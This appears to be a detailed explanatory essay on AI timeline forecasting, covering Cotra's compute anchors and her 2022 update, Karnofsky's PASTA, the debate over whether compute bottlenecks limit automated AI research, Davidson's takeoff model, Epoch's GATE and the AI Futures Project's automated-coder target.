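Specialisation could reduce the compute needed much more by shortening the effective horizon length, the amount of experience in each data point. Cotra expected a long horizon because a model transforming the economy on its own would need to learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as a person. A collection of narrow models might not need that ability, since people could train a new model for each new job. Assuming a single model could therefore make her forecast too late, mainly by overstating the horizon, which affects her dates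 far more than model size does.

Karnofsky expected some combination of narrow systems to automate science. If the forecast was too late, he thought this was perhaps the most likely reason. When firms customise many systems for different tasks, more people get a chance to find something that works unusually well. He did not estimate the cost of such a combination, which would have required specifying which systems it contained and how much training each needed. Estimating the cost of a single model avoids this problem.

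### Useful models below the bar

Cotra expected narrower models to be useful. When she wrote the report in July 2020, language models were already completing programmers' code. The 2019 tool TabNine used a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 trained on about 2 million files from the code-sharing site GitHub, and Microsoft's IntelliCode Compose was trained on 1.2 billion lines of code. Cotra thought such tools were already slightly useful, and that developers could improve them by rewarding them for code that runs without errors, passes tests or gets good ratings from reviewers.

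Her other examples included booking restaurants and medical appointments, finding citations and taking drive-through orders, which Apprente, a start-up McDonald's had already bought, was working to automate. She also included factory jobs such as tying knots, glueing and folding. Robots struggle with these because each item differs slightly, so a fixed movement fails. A neural network could learn to adjust, partly by practising in simulation.

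All this work breaks up into short, fairly repetitive pieces, and developers can collect examples of each one or build an environment where a model can practise it. Cotra estimated that short-horizon models could take over or speed up more than 5 per cent of human work, and she guessed that this held whether one measured work by hours, wages or value added. Her estimate was about what training could achieve, and she allowed that some of these models might not yet be worth the money.

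Cotra warned that automating a given share of work would reduce the share of people in the workforce by much less, because machines complement the people who do the remaining tasks and new technology creates new work. Technology has taken over most of the work people did in 1500, which was mainly farming, but she understood this to have had little or no long-term effect on the proportion of people who can find work. A firm that uses a model for its routine calls, for example, might keep most of its staff to handle complicated complaints.

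Employment figures could therefore stay almost the same while AI took over a good deal of work. Output would change more, but not by enough to meet Cotra's threshold, which requires growth of about 32 per cent every year. Under Davidson's formula, automating 5 per cent of tasks raises output only once, by 5 to 17 per cent.

### The years before the threshold

Cotra's calculation estimates when the transformative model becomes affordable, but it doesn't describe the years before then. Weaker models could change the economy during those years and bring the date forward. Their revenue could pay for larger training runs, and coding tools could speed up the research that makes training cheaper.

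Karnofsky described this as a possible feedback loop, in which profitable uses of AI attract investment, the investment improves chips and algorithms, and those improvements lead to more profitable uses. He also thought that a model the size of a human brain might earn a lot of money even if it could not do the hardest things people do.

Cotra's 2020 trends don't include this loop, because chip prices, spending and algorithms improve at preset rates regardless of what AI can do. If training a transformative model takes four orders of magnitude more effective compute than a project can afford, closing the gap takes a little over ten years at her growth rates. If weaker models double the rate of progress after the first two orders of magnitude, it takes just under eight.

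In 2022 she listed this omission among her reasons for expecting transformative AI sooner. A reader asked whether the ability to automate AI development was the kind of sudden leap she had said she did not expect. She replied that coding models already helped a little with some parts of a researcher's work, and that later ones would take on more complex parts. She thought this could happen quickly, but she did not expect a period of little change before "something snaps into place". If she is right, the economy will already differ a good deal from the 2020 economy in her test by the time somebody releases the first transformative model.

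### PASTA

Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, proposed a narrower target called PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA is an AI system, or a collection of them, that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. It does not have to do most people's jobs to be transformative, because its discoveries would change the rest of the economy.

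Karnofsky suggested that the model might need to, for example, learn science from teachers, textbooks and homework as effectively as a person, and advance science by asking questions, doing analyses and writing papers.

Although PASTA can be a collection of AI systems, Karnofsky based his forecast of its arrival on Cotra's calculation, which estimates the cost of training a single model. He pictured a model ten times the size of a human brain, practising tasks that each take days, weeks or months of thought. Training it in 2021 would have cost roughly a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. At Cotra's 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, that would buy 10^35 FLOP, close to the median of her medium-horizon anchor.

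The cost of training depends heavily on whether developers can break scientific work into short pieces. In Karnofsky's example, a model that has made a million attempts at writing the next sentence of a half-finished essay can write a whole one by repeating that step, without practising on whole essays. If research works the same way, training might cost thousands of times less. It is harder to see how this would work for choosing a research question, since it can take years to find out whether the choice was good.

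### Cotra's lower bar

In 2020, Cotra expected a transformative model to do almost everything remote workers do. By 2022, she thought it only had to automate most of the tasks in machine-learning research and engineering, enough to make AI progress many times faster. This would then produce much better AI, which could automate science.

She explained the saving with a simplified example. Suppose that AI researchers need ten more years of work to build an AI scientist. If they suddenly get AI systems that do this research and make the field progress ten times faster, they need only one more year. A model that automates AI research would therefore transform the world almost as soon as one that automates science directly. The new model counts as transformative because of what it leads to, even though it might be no use in a hospital or a law firm.

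The lower bar reduces the size of the model needed, because automating one field should be easier than automating all of them. Cotra expected the model to be appreciably smaller but gave no figure.

It also shortens the horizon, because AI development is unusually easy to learn from short data points. Developers have plenty of training material in public code, their companies' private code and records of what engineers type, and existing models can generate more. Code also shows most of the reasoning behind it, while a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimenting that led to the result. Many improvements come from small changes to a network's design or training algorithm, and a model can propose and test many of these.

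In 2020 she had raised her estimate of the horizon to several subjective hours because she thought the model would need to learn new skills efficiently. Over the next two years she saw little evidence that developers could train such a model with less compute than she had thought, but she stopped believing that the first transformative models would need this ability. She now thought that coding models that learn inefficiently, and do work close to what they saw in training, could speed up AI research before efficient learners arrived.

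She also gave significant weight to a simpler possibility, in which developers scale up a language model to roughly the size of a brain and need little other training. The horizon would then be about one subjective second, compared with an average of about 32 seconds in her short-horizon anchor.

The formula in her report gives about 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP for a one-second horizon and a model of the original size. If the model is also a tenth of that size, an illustrative figure, the formula gives about 10^29 FLOP. At Cotra's 2020 growth rates, a project could afford that around 2030, compared with 2043 for the medium-horizon median.

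One reader accepted that automated search would yield some progress in AI but questioned whether that progress would be explosive, since small changes to existing designs might soon run out. A learning algorithm efficient enough for scientific research would be a new invention, which a model cannot find simply by trying thousands of variations on existing algorithms.

Cotra also had some reasons to expect transformative AI later, but she found them much weaker. One was a 2022 result from DeepMind's language model Chinchilla. Her report had assumed that a network with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as much data. The Chinchilla result implied that such a network should get ten times as much data, so a brain-sized network would take more compute to train than she had estimated.

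A reader objected that a better training method could hardly delay transformative AI. Another replied that if the model has to be a certain size, needing more data delays it, but if it has to reach a certain level of performance, a better training method brings it closer. The objection is a good one, because a transformative model is defined by what it can do. The delay comes from estimating the model's size from the brain.

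### The new probabilities

Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from about 15 per cent to 35 per cent, and moved her median from about 2050 to 2040. The table shows the probability her forecast implies for each period, and the chance that transformative AI arrives in that period if it has not arrived before.

| Period | Probability by the end | Added per year | Chance in this period if not before |
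|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2026 | 10% | 2.5 points | 10% |
| 2026 to 2030 | 15% | 1.25 points | 6% |
| 2030 to 2036 | 35% | 3.3 points | 24% |
| 2036 to 2040 | 50% | 3.75 points | 23% |
| 2040 to 2050 | 60% | 1 point | 20% |

Readers noticed the dip in the late 2020s and the steep drop after 2040. One suggested moving the 10 per cent from 2026 to 2027 or 2028, and another suggested lowering the 2026 figure to 5 per cent. Cotra defended the general shape of the drop, saying that the rapid growth in training budgets could not last and that each year would add less probability once it slowed. A reader agreed that growth would slow at some point, but replied that Cotra would have to be quite sure this would happen around 2040 to justify such a sharp drop.

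She described the numbers as volatile and mentioned pressures in both directions. A large change might make her previous forecast look unreasonable, which was a reason to change it too little. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and for two years she had heard constant criticism that her dates were too late and hardly any that they were too early.

Cotra's reasons for the change did not include faster measured progress in algorithms. One reader asked whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every two and a half years, having heard that newer data suggested a doubling every year. Astral Codex Ten later identified the slower rate as the main error in the 2020 forecast. Cotra had moved her date in the right direction, but largely by changing what the model had to do.

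### Whether labour or compute limits AI research

The new bar works only if automating researchers' work greatly speeds up AI progress. The blogger nostalgebraist doubted this in a comment on the update. To him, Cotra's argument seemed to assume that a shortage of human labour was the bottleneck in AI research, and slowed it by a large factor. He thought computing power limited even many small experiments, and was a major constraint on the large ones that usually set new records.

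His examples came from benchmarks on which progress had surprised forecasters. Minerva held the record on MATH, a set of competition math problems. Google had made it by training its huge PaLM model further and using mostly existing techniques. Chinchilla held the record on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, and took as much compute to train as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. In both cases, developers had combined fairly simple methods with enormous amounts of compute. If one removed the people entirely, he wrote, "the computers still only go as far as they go".

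Chinchilla is a mixed example. It did better than Gopher with about the same compute because of a more careful analysis of how to use that compute, but the analysis also required experiments. Nostalgebraist accepted that labour limits the work of making computers faster, including work on the specialised software for large training runs. He thought this work would be harder to automate because companies keep much of the relevant code private.

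His objection affects Cotra's arithmetic even if labour is the only limit on better algorithms. In her 2020 trends, better algorithms supply about 0.4 of the 1.3 yearly doublings in effective compute, and cheaper chips and bigger budgets supply the rest. Making algorithmic progress ten times faster raises the total to 4.9 doublings, just under four times the original rate. Ten years of progress would then take about 2.7 years instead of one, or about two years at the growth rates Epoch AI has measured. Her 2020 ceilings would also stop algorithmic progress early, since the medium-horizon requirement can fall only 1,000-fold, or about ten halvings. At ten times the original 0.4 a year, that would take only two and a half years.

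How much faster algorithms would improve depends on how well labour can replace compute in research. Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). If labour and compute start out equally important and compute stays fixed, multiplying labour by L speeds up progress by

(½ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ρ measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. When ρ is below zero, the two are complements, and extra labour is worth less and less without extra compute. When ρ is zero, the formula becomes the square root of L. When ρ is above zero, labour can replace compute without limit.

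Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a ρ of −0.2, which caps the speed-up at about 30-fold even with unlimited superintelligent researchers. The table also shows other values of ρ and the effect of 900 times as much labour.

| ρ | Speed-up from 900 times the labour | Speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30-fold | No limit |
| −0.2 | 10-fold | 32-fold |
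| −0.5 | 3.7-fold | 4-fold |
| −1 | 2-fold | 2-fold |

Cotra's tenfold speed-up therefore fits a ρ of about −0.2. With a ρ of −1, ten years of research would still take five years, and the lower bar would be much less informative about when the world changes. The result also depends on the starting balance between labor and compute. OpenAI reportedly spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Weighting labor and compute in that proportion, with a ρ of −0.2, reduces the speed-up from tenfold to about sixfold and the cap from 32-fold to about 14-fold.

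The figure of 900 comes from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies. They considered a scenario in which 30 digital copies replace each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The main conclusion was that compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck, because finding better algorithms often requires experiments that use a lot of compute. The sample is small, but the researchers have firsthand knowledge of what slows their work.

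The most direct measurement is inconclusive. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute in two ways. When they counted all of a company's research compute, labour could easily replace it (ρ was above zero). When they accounted for the scale of experiments on the most advanced models, labour and compute were complements.

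The difference comes from what counts as a useful experiment. A company with more chips can run many more experiments if researchers can learn what they need from small models, but the number may hardly rise if they have to test ideas on models close to the largest in existence, because those models have grown along with the supply of chips. The dispute therefore depends largely on how often results from small models hold for large ones. Both estimates are also based on a short period in which people did nearly all the research, and the relationship could change once AI does it.

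History gives some reason to doubt the lowest values of ρ. A reader of Forethought's essay pointed out that in the 13 years since AlexNet, the compute available for AI experiments had changed by about eight orders of magnitude, while the labour devoted to frontier research had changed by only three or four. If the two inputs had been strong complements throughout, one of them should have become so plentiful that more of it was almost worthless, but companies have kept paying heavily for both.

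The CES formula may also be the wrong tool for judging whether progress would keep accelerating. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R and D process* objects that the formula describes only how labour and compute combine within a single period. Better algorithms found in one year could let the same chips run more experiments in the next, so a modest speed-up could grow over time even though the formula limits it in any one year.

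Besides a shortage of compute, duplicated research could also slow progress. Trammell (2026) notes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a factory with twice as much of everything can make at least twice as many goods. But if two research teams make the same discovery, the second adds almost nothing, because one copy of an idea is enough for everybody. Doubling every input to research, including compute, may therefore less than double the rate of progress. In Forethought's scenario, this problem would reduce the value of the 30 copies more than the value of thinking 30 times as fast, since a single fast researcher has no colleague whose work it might duplicate.

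Forecasters have begun to include some acceleration in their near-term estimates. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) reported that its writer, who had expected that year's progress to be slightly slower than in 2025, now expected it to be a decent amount faster, partly because AI had become more useful for AI research. The focus on software engineering fits Cotra's 2022 argument, since she expected coding to be easier to automate than other research. But "a decent amount faster" is far less than tenfold, and the smaller speed-up is possible at every value of ρ in the table.

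## Shares of tasks in place of one threshold

Cotra lowered her threshold in 2022, but her forecast still depended on one model crossing it. Tom Davidson's 2023 framework for Open Philanthropy replaces the threshold with a scale, the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do. In his post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he asked whether human-level AI would arrive suddenly or after many years of AI that was nearly as capable. A forecast like Cotra's can't answer that, because it gives no dates for the weaker systems that come before the transformative model.

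The scale also changes how the forecast treats economic growth. Cotra assumed that a model with certain abilities would make the economy grow about ten times as fast. Davidson calculates growth from the share of tasks AI can do, the number of copies running and the stock of machines, so a transformative impact is a result of the calculation.

### Weighting tasks by wages

Davidson counts as cognitive any part of a job that somebody could do remotely or that the human brain does. He divides jobs into their smallest steps, so that AI either can or can't do each one, and weights each step by what people earned doing it:

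weight of a task = wages earned in 2020 while doing the task / all wages earned in 2020

Suppose an economy has two workers, each working 40 hours a week. A solicitor earns $80 an hour and an assistant earns $20.

| Task | Solicitor's hours | Assistant's hours | Wages earned | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing emails | 10 | 20 | $1,200 | 30% |
| Legal analysis | 30 | 0 | $2,400 | 60% |
| Scheduling | 0 | 20 | $400 | 10% |

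AI able to write the emails could do 30 per cent of this economy's tasks but not all of anyone's job. Adding the scheduling would raise the share to 40 per cent, although the two tasks take up 50 of the 80 hours worked. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes the scale as a share of human jobs, which is easier to picture but makes the early stages sound harder to reach than they are.

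The weights stay at their 2020 values because tasks tend to become a smaller part of the economy once they are automated, as farming did. If the weights changed every year, AI might appear to do a smaller share of tasks even if its abilities hadn't changed.

### "Readily perform" and "readily automate"

AI can readily perform a task if organisations would profit from doing the engineering and reorganising the work around it, and could finish within a year if they made this a priority. It can readily automate the task if there are also enough chips to run the copies needed to replace everyone doing it.

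These definitions divide up Cotra's condition that many copies of the model are running. Suppose a model is able to write emails as well as the solicitor does. It can readily perform the task if connecting it to the firm's client records takes three months and pays for itself, but not if the connection would take three years or cost more than it saved. Now suppose that people around the world write a billion emails a day and the available chips can produce only 100 million. AI can then readily perform the task but can't readily automate it. Automating a task takes more copies if workers have moved into it from tasks that AI already does, because there are more people to replace.

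Both definitions describe what could happen, so a firm that has never tried the model still counts as able to adopt it, and a law against using it doesn't lower the share of tasks. The definitions include up to a year of ordinary adoption effort but leave out regulation, staff resistance, plain delay and the price of running AI, which Davidson thought was already low.

### The two ends of the scale

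Davidson measured the transition from AI that can readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that can readily automate all of them. He admitted that the 20 per cent starting point was fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as automated driving, might be enough to reach 5 per cent, and by 50 per cent AI might already be close to transforming the economy.

If AI did 20 per cent of tasks, it could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. Workers receive about half of the world's output of roughly $100 trillion, and 20 per cent of that half is $10 trillion. The estimate should be lower because many tasks have a physical part that AI would not do, but higher because cheap AI would do more of each task than people did.

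A calculation based on reallocating workers gives a gain close to the $10 trillion estimate. If AI takes over 20 per cent of tasks, the people it replaces can move to the other 80 per cent, so each remaining task gets 25 per cent more labour. If half of output goes to labour and firms add no machines, output rises by about 12 per cent (1.25^0.5 = 1.12). In the longer run firms would also buy more machines, and the *Takeoff speeds report* estimates a gain of around 25 per cent before any adjustment for physical work.

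By the same arithmetic, 1 per cent of tasks is worth about $500 billion a year. Estimates of AI revenue when Davidson was writing ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, so he concluded that AI could readily automate less than 1 per cent of tasks.

AGI is at the other end. Davidson defines it as AI that can readily perform nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. One running copy is enough to meet this definition, but readily automating all the tasks takes enough copies to replace everyone. He thought AGI would probably take ten times as much compute to train as Cotra's transformative model, which doesn't have to do everything. He therefore raised her median requirement, which assumes 2020 algorithms, from about 10^35 FLOP to 10^36.

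In Davidson's model, AGI can also be a collection of systems. Each task has its own training and running requirements. He thought this fitted many specialised AIs better than one general AI. He expected that a single system better than people at nearly everything would follow soon after.

Replacing one threshold with shares of tasks only partly removes the assumption of a single model. Davidson's calculation still uses the size of the largest training run to determine which tasks AI can do, so, like Cotra's, it gives too late a date if many modest models can together do what one huge model does.

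### The effective FLOP gap

The effective FLOP gap is how much more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can readily perform 20 per cent of tasks. Davidson's best guess was four orders of magnitude, from 10^32 to 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, though he considered one to eight plausible. Cotra's transformative model, at 10^35 FLOP, would be three orders of magnitude above the 20 per cent level and one below AGI.

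The case for a wide gap is that some tasks are much easier for AI than others. Lukas Finnveden extrapolated the scores of OpenAI's GPT models on a set of benchmarks, and found that the first benchmark would pass 90 per cent with four or five orders of magnitude less computation than the last. Davidson reduced this to three, because developers had since learned to train more efficiently, then added two because real work varies more than benchmarks do. The training method can make as large a difference. AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, had about as many parameters as GPT-1 but took roughly 10,000 times as much computation to train. If the easier tasks need an effective horizon of ten seconds while the hardest need a month, the difference in horizon alone accounts for about five orders of magnitude.

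Comparisons between brains suggest a narrower gap. Davidson estimated from studies of people that a 10 per cent larger brain goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase in size is about 24 such steps, which would add some 110 points and raise an IQ of 45 to 155. If training compute grows with the square of model size, the gap would be two orders of magnitude. Davidson himself called it a heroic step to extend a weak correlation this far. The estimate also ignores how uneven AI's abilities are, since a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers and somebody with an IQ of 45 can't.

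Practical difficulties in using AI also narrow the gap. For example, there might be 100 basic tasks, with many jobs each involving 90 of them. If a firm can use AI in a job only once AI can do 80 of those 90 tasks, AI will be able to do nearly everything before it is much use anywhere, and firms will then automate most jobs at about the same time.

The gap also depends on how much compute AGI needs. Davidson doubted that AI trained with 10^27 FLOP could readily perform 20 per cent of tasks, so if AGI needed 10^36, the gap could be at most nine orders of magnitude. If AGI needed only 10^30, the gap could be at most three, and in that case his best guess was two to three. His best guess was five to six if AGI needed 10^38 or more.

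Davidson then needed a share of tasks for every level of compute in between. In his curve, each extra order of magnitude adds more tasks, and going from 1 to 20 per cent takes half as many orders of magnitude as going from 20 to 100. With the best-guess gap, AI can readily perform 1 per cent of tasks at 10^30 FLOP, 20 per cent at 10^32 and all of them at 10^36. Davidson thought the first stretch was at least as long as the second. He shortened it because some of the scenarios he wanted to consider would otherwise imply that the AI of 2022 could already do well over 1 per cent of tasks, which was inconsistent with the revenue figures.

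### How the Full Takeoff Model works

The Full Takeoff Model is a simulation that moves AI along this curve. Epoch AI wrote the code. In each time step it does the following:

1. Multiply the efficiency of algorithms, the FLOP that a dollar buys and the dollars spent on the largest training run. The result is the effective compute of that run.
2. Use the curve to find the share of tasks that AI can readily perform, and check that there is enough running compute to replace the people doing them.
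3. Combine the work of people, AI and machines to get the amount of research on algorithms, the amount of research on chips, and world output.
4. Update the efficiency of algorithms, the price of computation and the budget for training, and repeat.

The third step is the one that Cotra's 2020 trends left out. In a simplified version without bottlenecks, the amount of research on algorithms is

research = L^(1 − f) × C^f

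where L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute used to run AI researchers, and f is the share of research tasks that AI does. When f is zero, only people matter. When f is 0.25, doubling the compute adds 19 per cent to research, and when f is 1 it doubles research.

Better algorithms therefore help in two ways. They make the largest training run more effective, which raises f, and they let the same chips run more AI researchers, which raises C. Better chips help in the same two ways, but more slowly, because they take time to manufacture. Automation in the rest of the economy raises output, which pays for more chips.

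At first these effects are small compared with the growth in human effort. Davidson assumed that once AI could readily automate about 6 per cent of tasks, governments and companies would "wake up" to its value. Spending on chip research would then grow by about 17 per cent a year instead of 4, and within a few years the largest training run would use about a tenth of the world's computation. In the simplified version, once AI does about a quarter of the tasks, it contributes more to research on algorithms and chips than the growing number of people does. For spending on chips, the corresponding share is about 45 per cent. Both shares would be somewhat higher with bottlenecks included.

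In the full model, a shortage of machines limits both output and chip research. Unlimited AI labour alone raises output only about fourfold. Computation for experiments similarly limits research on algorithms.

With Davidson's best guesses, automation makes the move from 20 to 100 per cent about 2.5 times as fast. He noticed that a simple calculation gives the same number. Suppose that progress speeds up in inverse proportion to the distance left, so that it is twice as fast at the halfway point. Covering the last 80 per cent of the distance then takes 0.8^2 / 2 = 0.32 units of time, compared with 0.8 units at a constant speed, and 0.8 / 0.32 = 2.5. The agreement is probably partly luck, but the calculation shows why automation has such a large effect. Most of the time saved comes near the end, when AI does most of the research.

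If the AGI requirement stays the same, a wider gap makes the transition slower but brings AGI sooner. With a requirement of 10^36 FLOP and a gap of two orders of magnitude, AI can't readily perform 20 per cent of tasks until a training run reaches 10^34 FLOP. With a gap of six, it can do so at 10^30 FLOP, which gives it many more years to speed up the remaining research.

### Running compute in place of training compute

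Davidson's best guess was that AGI takes 10^36 FLOP to train and 10^16 FLOP per second to run. By the time a developer could train it, the available chips could run about ten trillion copies, while only tens of thousands of people were working on software for the leading AI systems. That is far more labour than anyone would need, so he considered using some of it to make a weaker model perform better.

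OpenAI found that having a model write 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best improved its results as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson's example applies this trade-off to AGI. Suppose developers train a model with 10^34 FLOP, a hundredth of what AGI requires, at a time when the chips could run 100 billion AGIs. If the weaker model needs 100 times as much thinking to do the same work, the chips still provide the labour of a billion AGIs.

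He thought this could cut the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, which brings his best-guess date forward by about five years. His example trades training compute for running compute one for one. Ord's later rule of thumb requires more running compute, about 700 times as much for a training run a hundred times smaller. The chips would then provide the labour of about 140 million AGIs, still many times the number of human researchers.

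The trade works because the assumed training requirement is so large. If it were 10^32 FLOP, extra thinking would soon use up the surplus of copies. The trade also may not work for every task, and Davidson ranked the limit on it among the inputs that most affected his results.

### From 20 to 100 per cent in three years

The median transition takes about three years. Davidson reached it by adding one consideration at a time.

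| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Growing human investment only, simple version | 8 |
| The same, with delays and bottlenecks | 12 |
| With AI automation | 5 |
| With uncertain inputs, median of many simulations | 4 |
| With AI research possibly easier to automate than other work | 3 |

The fourth row is shorter than the third because simulations with a low AGI requirement can't have a wide gap. Including uncertainty therefore lowers the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

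In the final version, he ran 10,000 simulations with an AGI requirement based on Cotra's distribution, then repeated them with a much lower requirement. The lengths in the table are conditional on full automation happening by 2100.

| | Median requirement about 10^36 FLOP | Median requirement about 10^31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Years from 20% to 100%, 10th percentile | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Median | 2.9 | 1.7 |
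| 90th percentile | 12.5 | 6.1 |
| Year AI can readily automate everything, 10th percentile | 2029 | 2027 |
| Median | 2043 | 2033 |
| 90th percentile | 2100 or later | 2054 |

A three-year transition can still be gradual, in the sense that it has no sudden jumps. Astral Codex Ten compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, which is also a continuous slope. Davidson himself also put the median at three years, but with a wider range, from about four months at the 10th percentile to 20 years at the 90th. He added some probability of a sudden jump in ability, and otherwise expected real-world delays to make the transition about 30 per cent longer. He expected AI to become far better than people less than a year after AGI, because AGI would do more than ten times as much research on algorithms as people did.

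In the simulations, the median doubling time of world output is 21 years ten years before AI can readily automate everything. Five years before, it is 8.4 years, and two years before, it is 2.4. The simulated economy therefore reaches Cotra's growth threshold, a doubling every two and a half years, about two years before full automation, when people can still do some cognitive tasks better than AI. This supports her view that a transformative model wouldn't have to match people at everything. But the growth figures are probably too high, because the model has no delays in adoption.

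### Where the ten years come from

Davidson's median of 2043 is ten years earlier than the 2053 he gave for Cotra's framework. He attributed the difference to three changes. With single best-guess inputs, help from AI before AGI brings the date forward by about six years, the use of running compute by about five, and faster growth in training budgets by about two. These add up to 13 years, but the model also includes delays that push the date back, and the 2043 figure is a median over thousands of simulations. The three estimates therefore indicate which changes matter most but don't divide up the ten years exactly.

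Davidson described the two forecasts as using the same training requirements, and they nearly do. He started from Cotra's distribution but made AGI ten times as hard to train as her transformative model, which moves his date later. He also cut the chance that all her anchors were too low from 10 to 4 per cent, which moves it earlier.

His best-guess scenarios put AGI, at 10^36 FLOP, in 2044, six years before Cotra's date of 2050 for transformative AI. But AGI is the harder target, and at Cotra's growth rates a tenfold larger requirement takes another 2.6 years to reach. For targets of equal difficulty, the new framework's date is therefore more like eight or nine years earlier.

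The share of tasks matters here because it lets AI contribute before it can do all of them. If AI contributed nothing until it crossed a single threshold, the six years would disappear.

### Deployment, measurement and new tasks

Davidson's model leaves out delays in adoption, so it overstates how much early AI earns and how much it speeds up research, and therefore predicts AGI too early. He thought this error was modest because AI research and chip-making have fewer regulations and no wary customers. The model's error is larger for the timing of economic effects. In the model, AI becomes able to add $10 trillion a year to the economy several years before it becomes dangerous, but Davidson thought it might become dangerous before it had actually added that much.

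The share of tasks is also hard to measure. In principle, somebody could list what every worker does, note the pay, and judge whether AI could do each step after a year of preparation. Davidson accepted that this would take many arbitrary decisions, and said that a sceptic could treat the percentage as an arbitrary scale from the AI of 2022 to AGI. That works for the simulation, but the forecast is much harder to check if nobody can say whether AI is at 5 per cent or 15. Records of what people use AI for, such as those behind the 14 per cent estimate of Korinek and colleagues, don't measure the share either, because they include tasks AI only helps with and omit tasks it could do but nobody has tried.

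One objection is that machines have already taken over most of the work people did in 1700, and growth did not explode. Davidson replied that the effect on growth depends on how quickly tasks are automated. Automating 90 per cent of tasks raises output per person at least tenfold, which amounts to growth of less than 1 per cent a year over three centuries but more than 20 per cent a year over a decade. The arithmetic is correct, but the reply depends on the transition being as quick as the model predicts.

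Davidson took more seriously the objection that people will find new work that isn't on the 2020 list. He answered by treating a new task as a new use for an old one that AI can't yet do. If people start checking legal advice written by AI, for example, the model can count this as more demand for judging arguments. This works as long as AGI can do the new tasks too, so the training requirement has to cover them. Davidson admitted that the objection made the percentage seem less meaningful to him.

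A fixed list also leaves out how tasks affect each other. When a firm automates one step, it often standardises the steps around it, which makes them easier for AI to do. Davidson thought this omission made both very fast and very slow transitions look more likely than they are.

### The requirement carried over from 2020

The AGI training requirement had the largest effect of any input on the speed of the transition, followed by the gap. Davidson took the requirement from Cotra, so his forecast also depends on her comparison of a model with a brain, her uncertainty about the horizon, and her assumption that 2020 methods would have worked with enough computation. Lowering the median requirement by five orders of magnitude moves the median date from 2043 to 2033, as large a change as switching from Cotra's framework to Davidson's.

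There are reasons to think the requirement should be higher. Davidson usually argues that a low requirement limits the gap, but his case for a slow transition argues from a large gap to a high requirement. If AI trained on short tasks earned trillions of dollars but full automation took training on tasks lasting months, the gap would be more than five orders of magnitude, and the requirement would have to be large enough to allow for it. AI also took decades to go from matching weak human players to matching the best in chess, Go and draughts, which makes a three-year passage through most of the economy seem quick. Data might also slow the transition. The model leaves it out, and high-quality data was not doubling every one to three years as the other inputs were.

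Davidson, however, kept Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, which proved much too slow. He estimated that a faster rate would make AGI arrive two to five years earlier.

Forecasters can use the scale to revise the requirement before AGI exists, as Crox later did. On Davidson's curve with a gap of four orders of magnitude, AGI takes a million times as much effective compute as AI that can readily perform 1 per cent of tasks. If a system trained with an effective 10^28 FLOP reached 1 per cent, the requirement would be about 10^34, a hundred times lower than Davidson's best guess. An error of one order of magnitude in the gap would change the requirement by a factor of about 30, because the distance from 1 to 20 per cent grows or shrinks in proportion to the gap.

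## Forecasting targets in 2025 and 2026

Davidson took his training requirement from Cotra, who had based it on the human brain. By 2025 forecasters had more evidence, because AI systems were doing programming and research with measurable results. In most newer forecasts, they still treat effective compute as the quantity that drives progress, but they infer how much is needed from what existing systems can do. They also choose a narrower target than an economy growing ten times as fast, usually the automation of AI research or of the programming it involves.

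### GATE's economy-wide target

*GATE*, the economic model that Epoch AI published in 2025, is an exception because its target is the share of all the economy's labour tasks that AI can do. The compute used to train AI and the compute used to run it together determine that share. The compute used to run AI also determines how many "digital workers" are available for each automated task. Their work raises output, and part of the extra output goes to more chips and research, which raises effective compute again.

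Davidson's simulation has a similar loop, but he set in advance how quickly spending would grow once firms noticed AI's value. In GATE, an imaginary planner chooses how much to invest in chips, research and ordinary machinery to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. In the standard version, the planner foresees everything, so it can invest long before the investment pays off. An optional setting makes the planner unsure how much compute is needed for automation, which would probably lead it to invest less.

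GATE simulates a path for automation and growth rather than giving one date. Users have to supply many assumptions, including the effective compute that full automation would need, which Cotra tried to estimate with her anchors.

The model keeps the link to economic growth but simplifies it. It doesn't distinguish manual tasks from cognitive ones, so enough compute automates bricklaying in the same way as bookkeeping. It also leaves out technological progress outside AI. Growth can come from digital workers and machines, but not from automated scientists discovering better materials or medicines, the route Cotra and Karnofsky thought mattered most.

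### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development. In December 2025 it published the AI Futures Model, whose main near-term target is the "automated coder". The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

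The model simulates the growth of effective compute and requires an estimate of how much is needed for an automated coder. The December version based this estimate on time horizons, a measure developed by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. A system with a four-hour time horizon succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, estimated that an automated coder would need a horizon of about 125 years.

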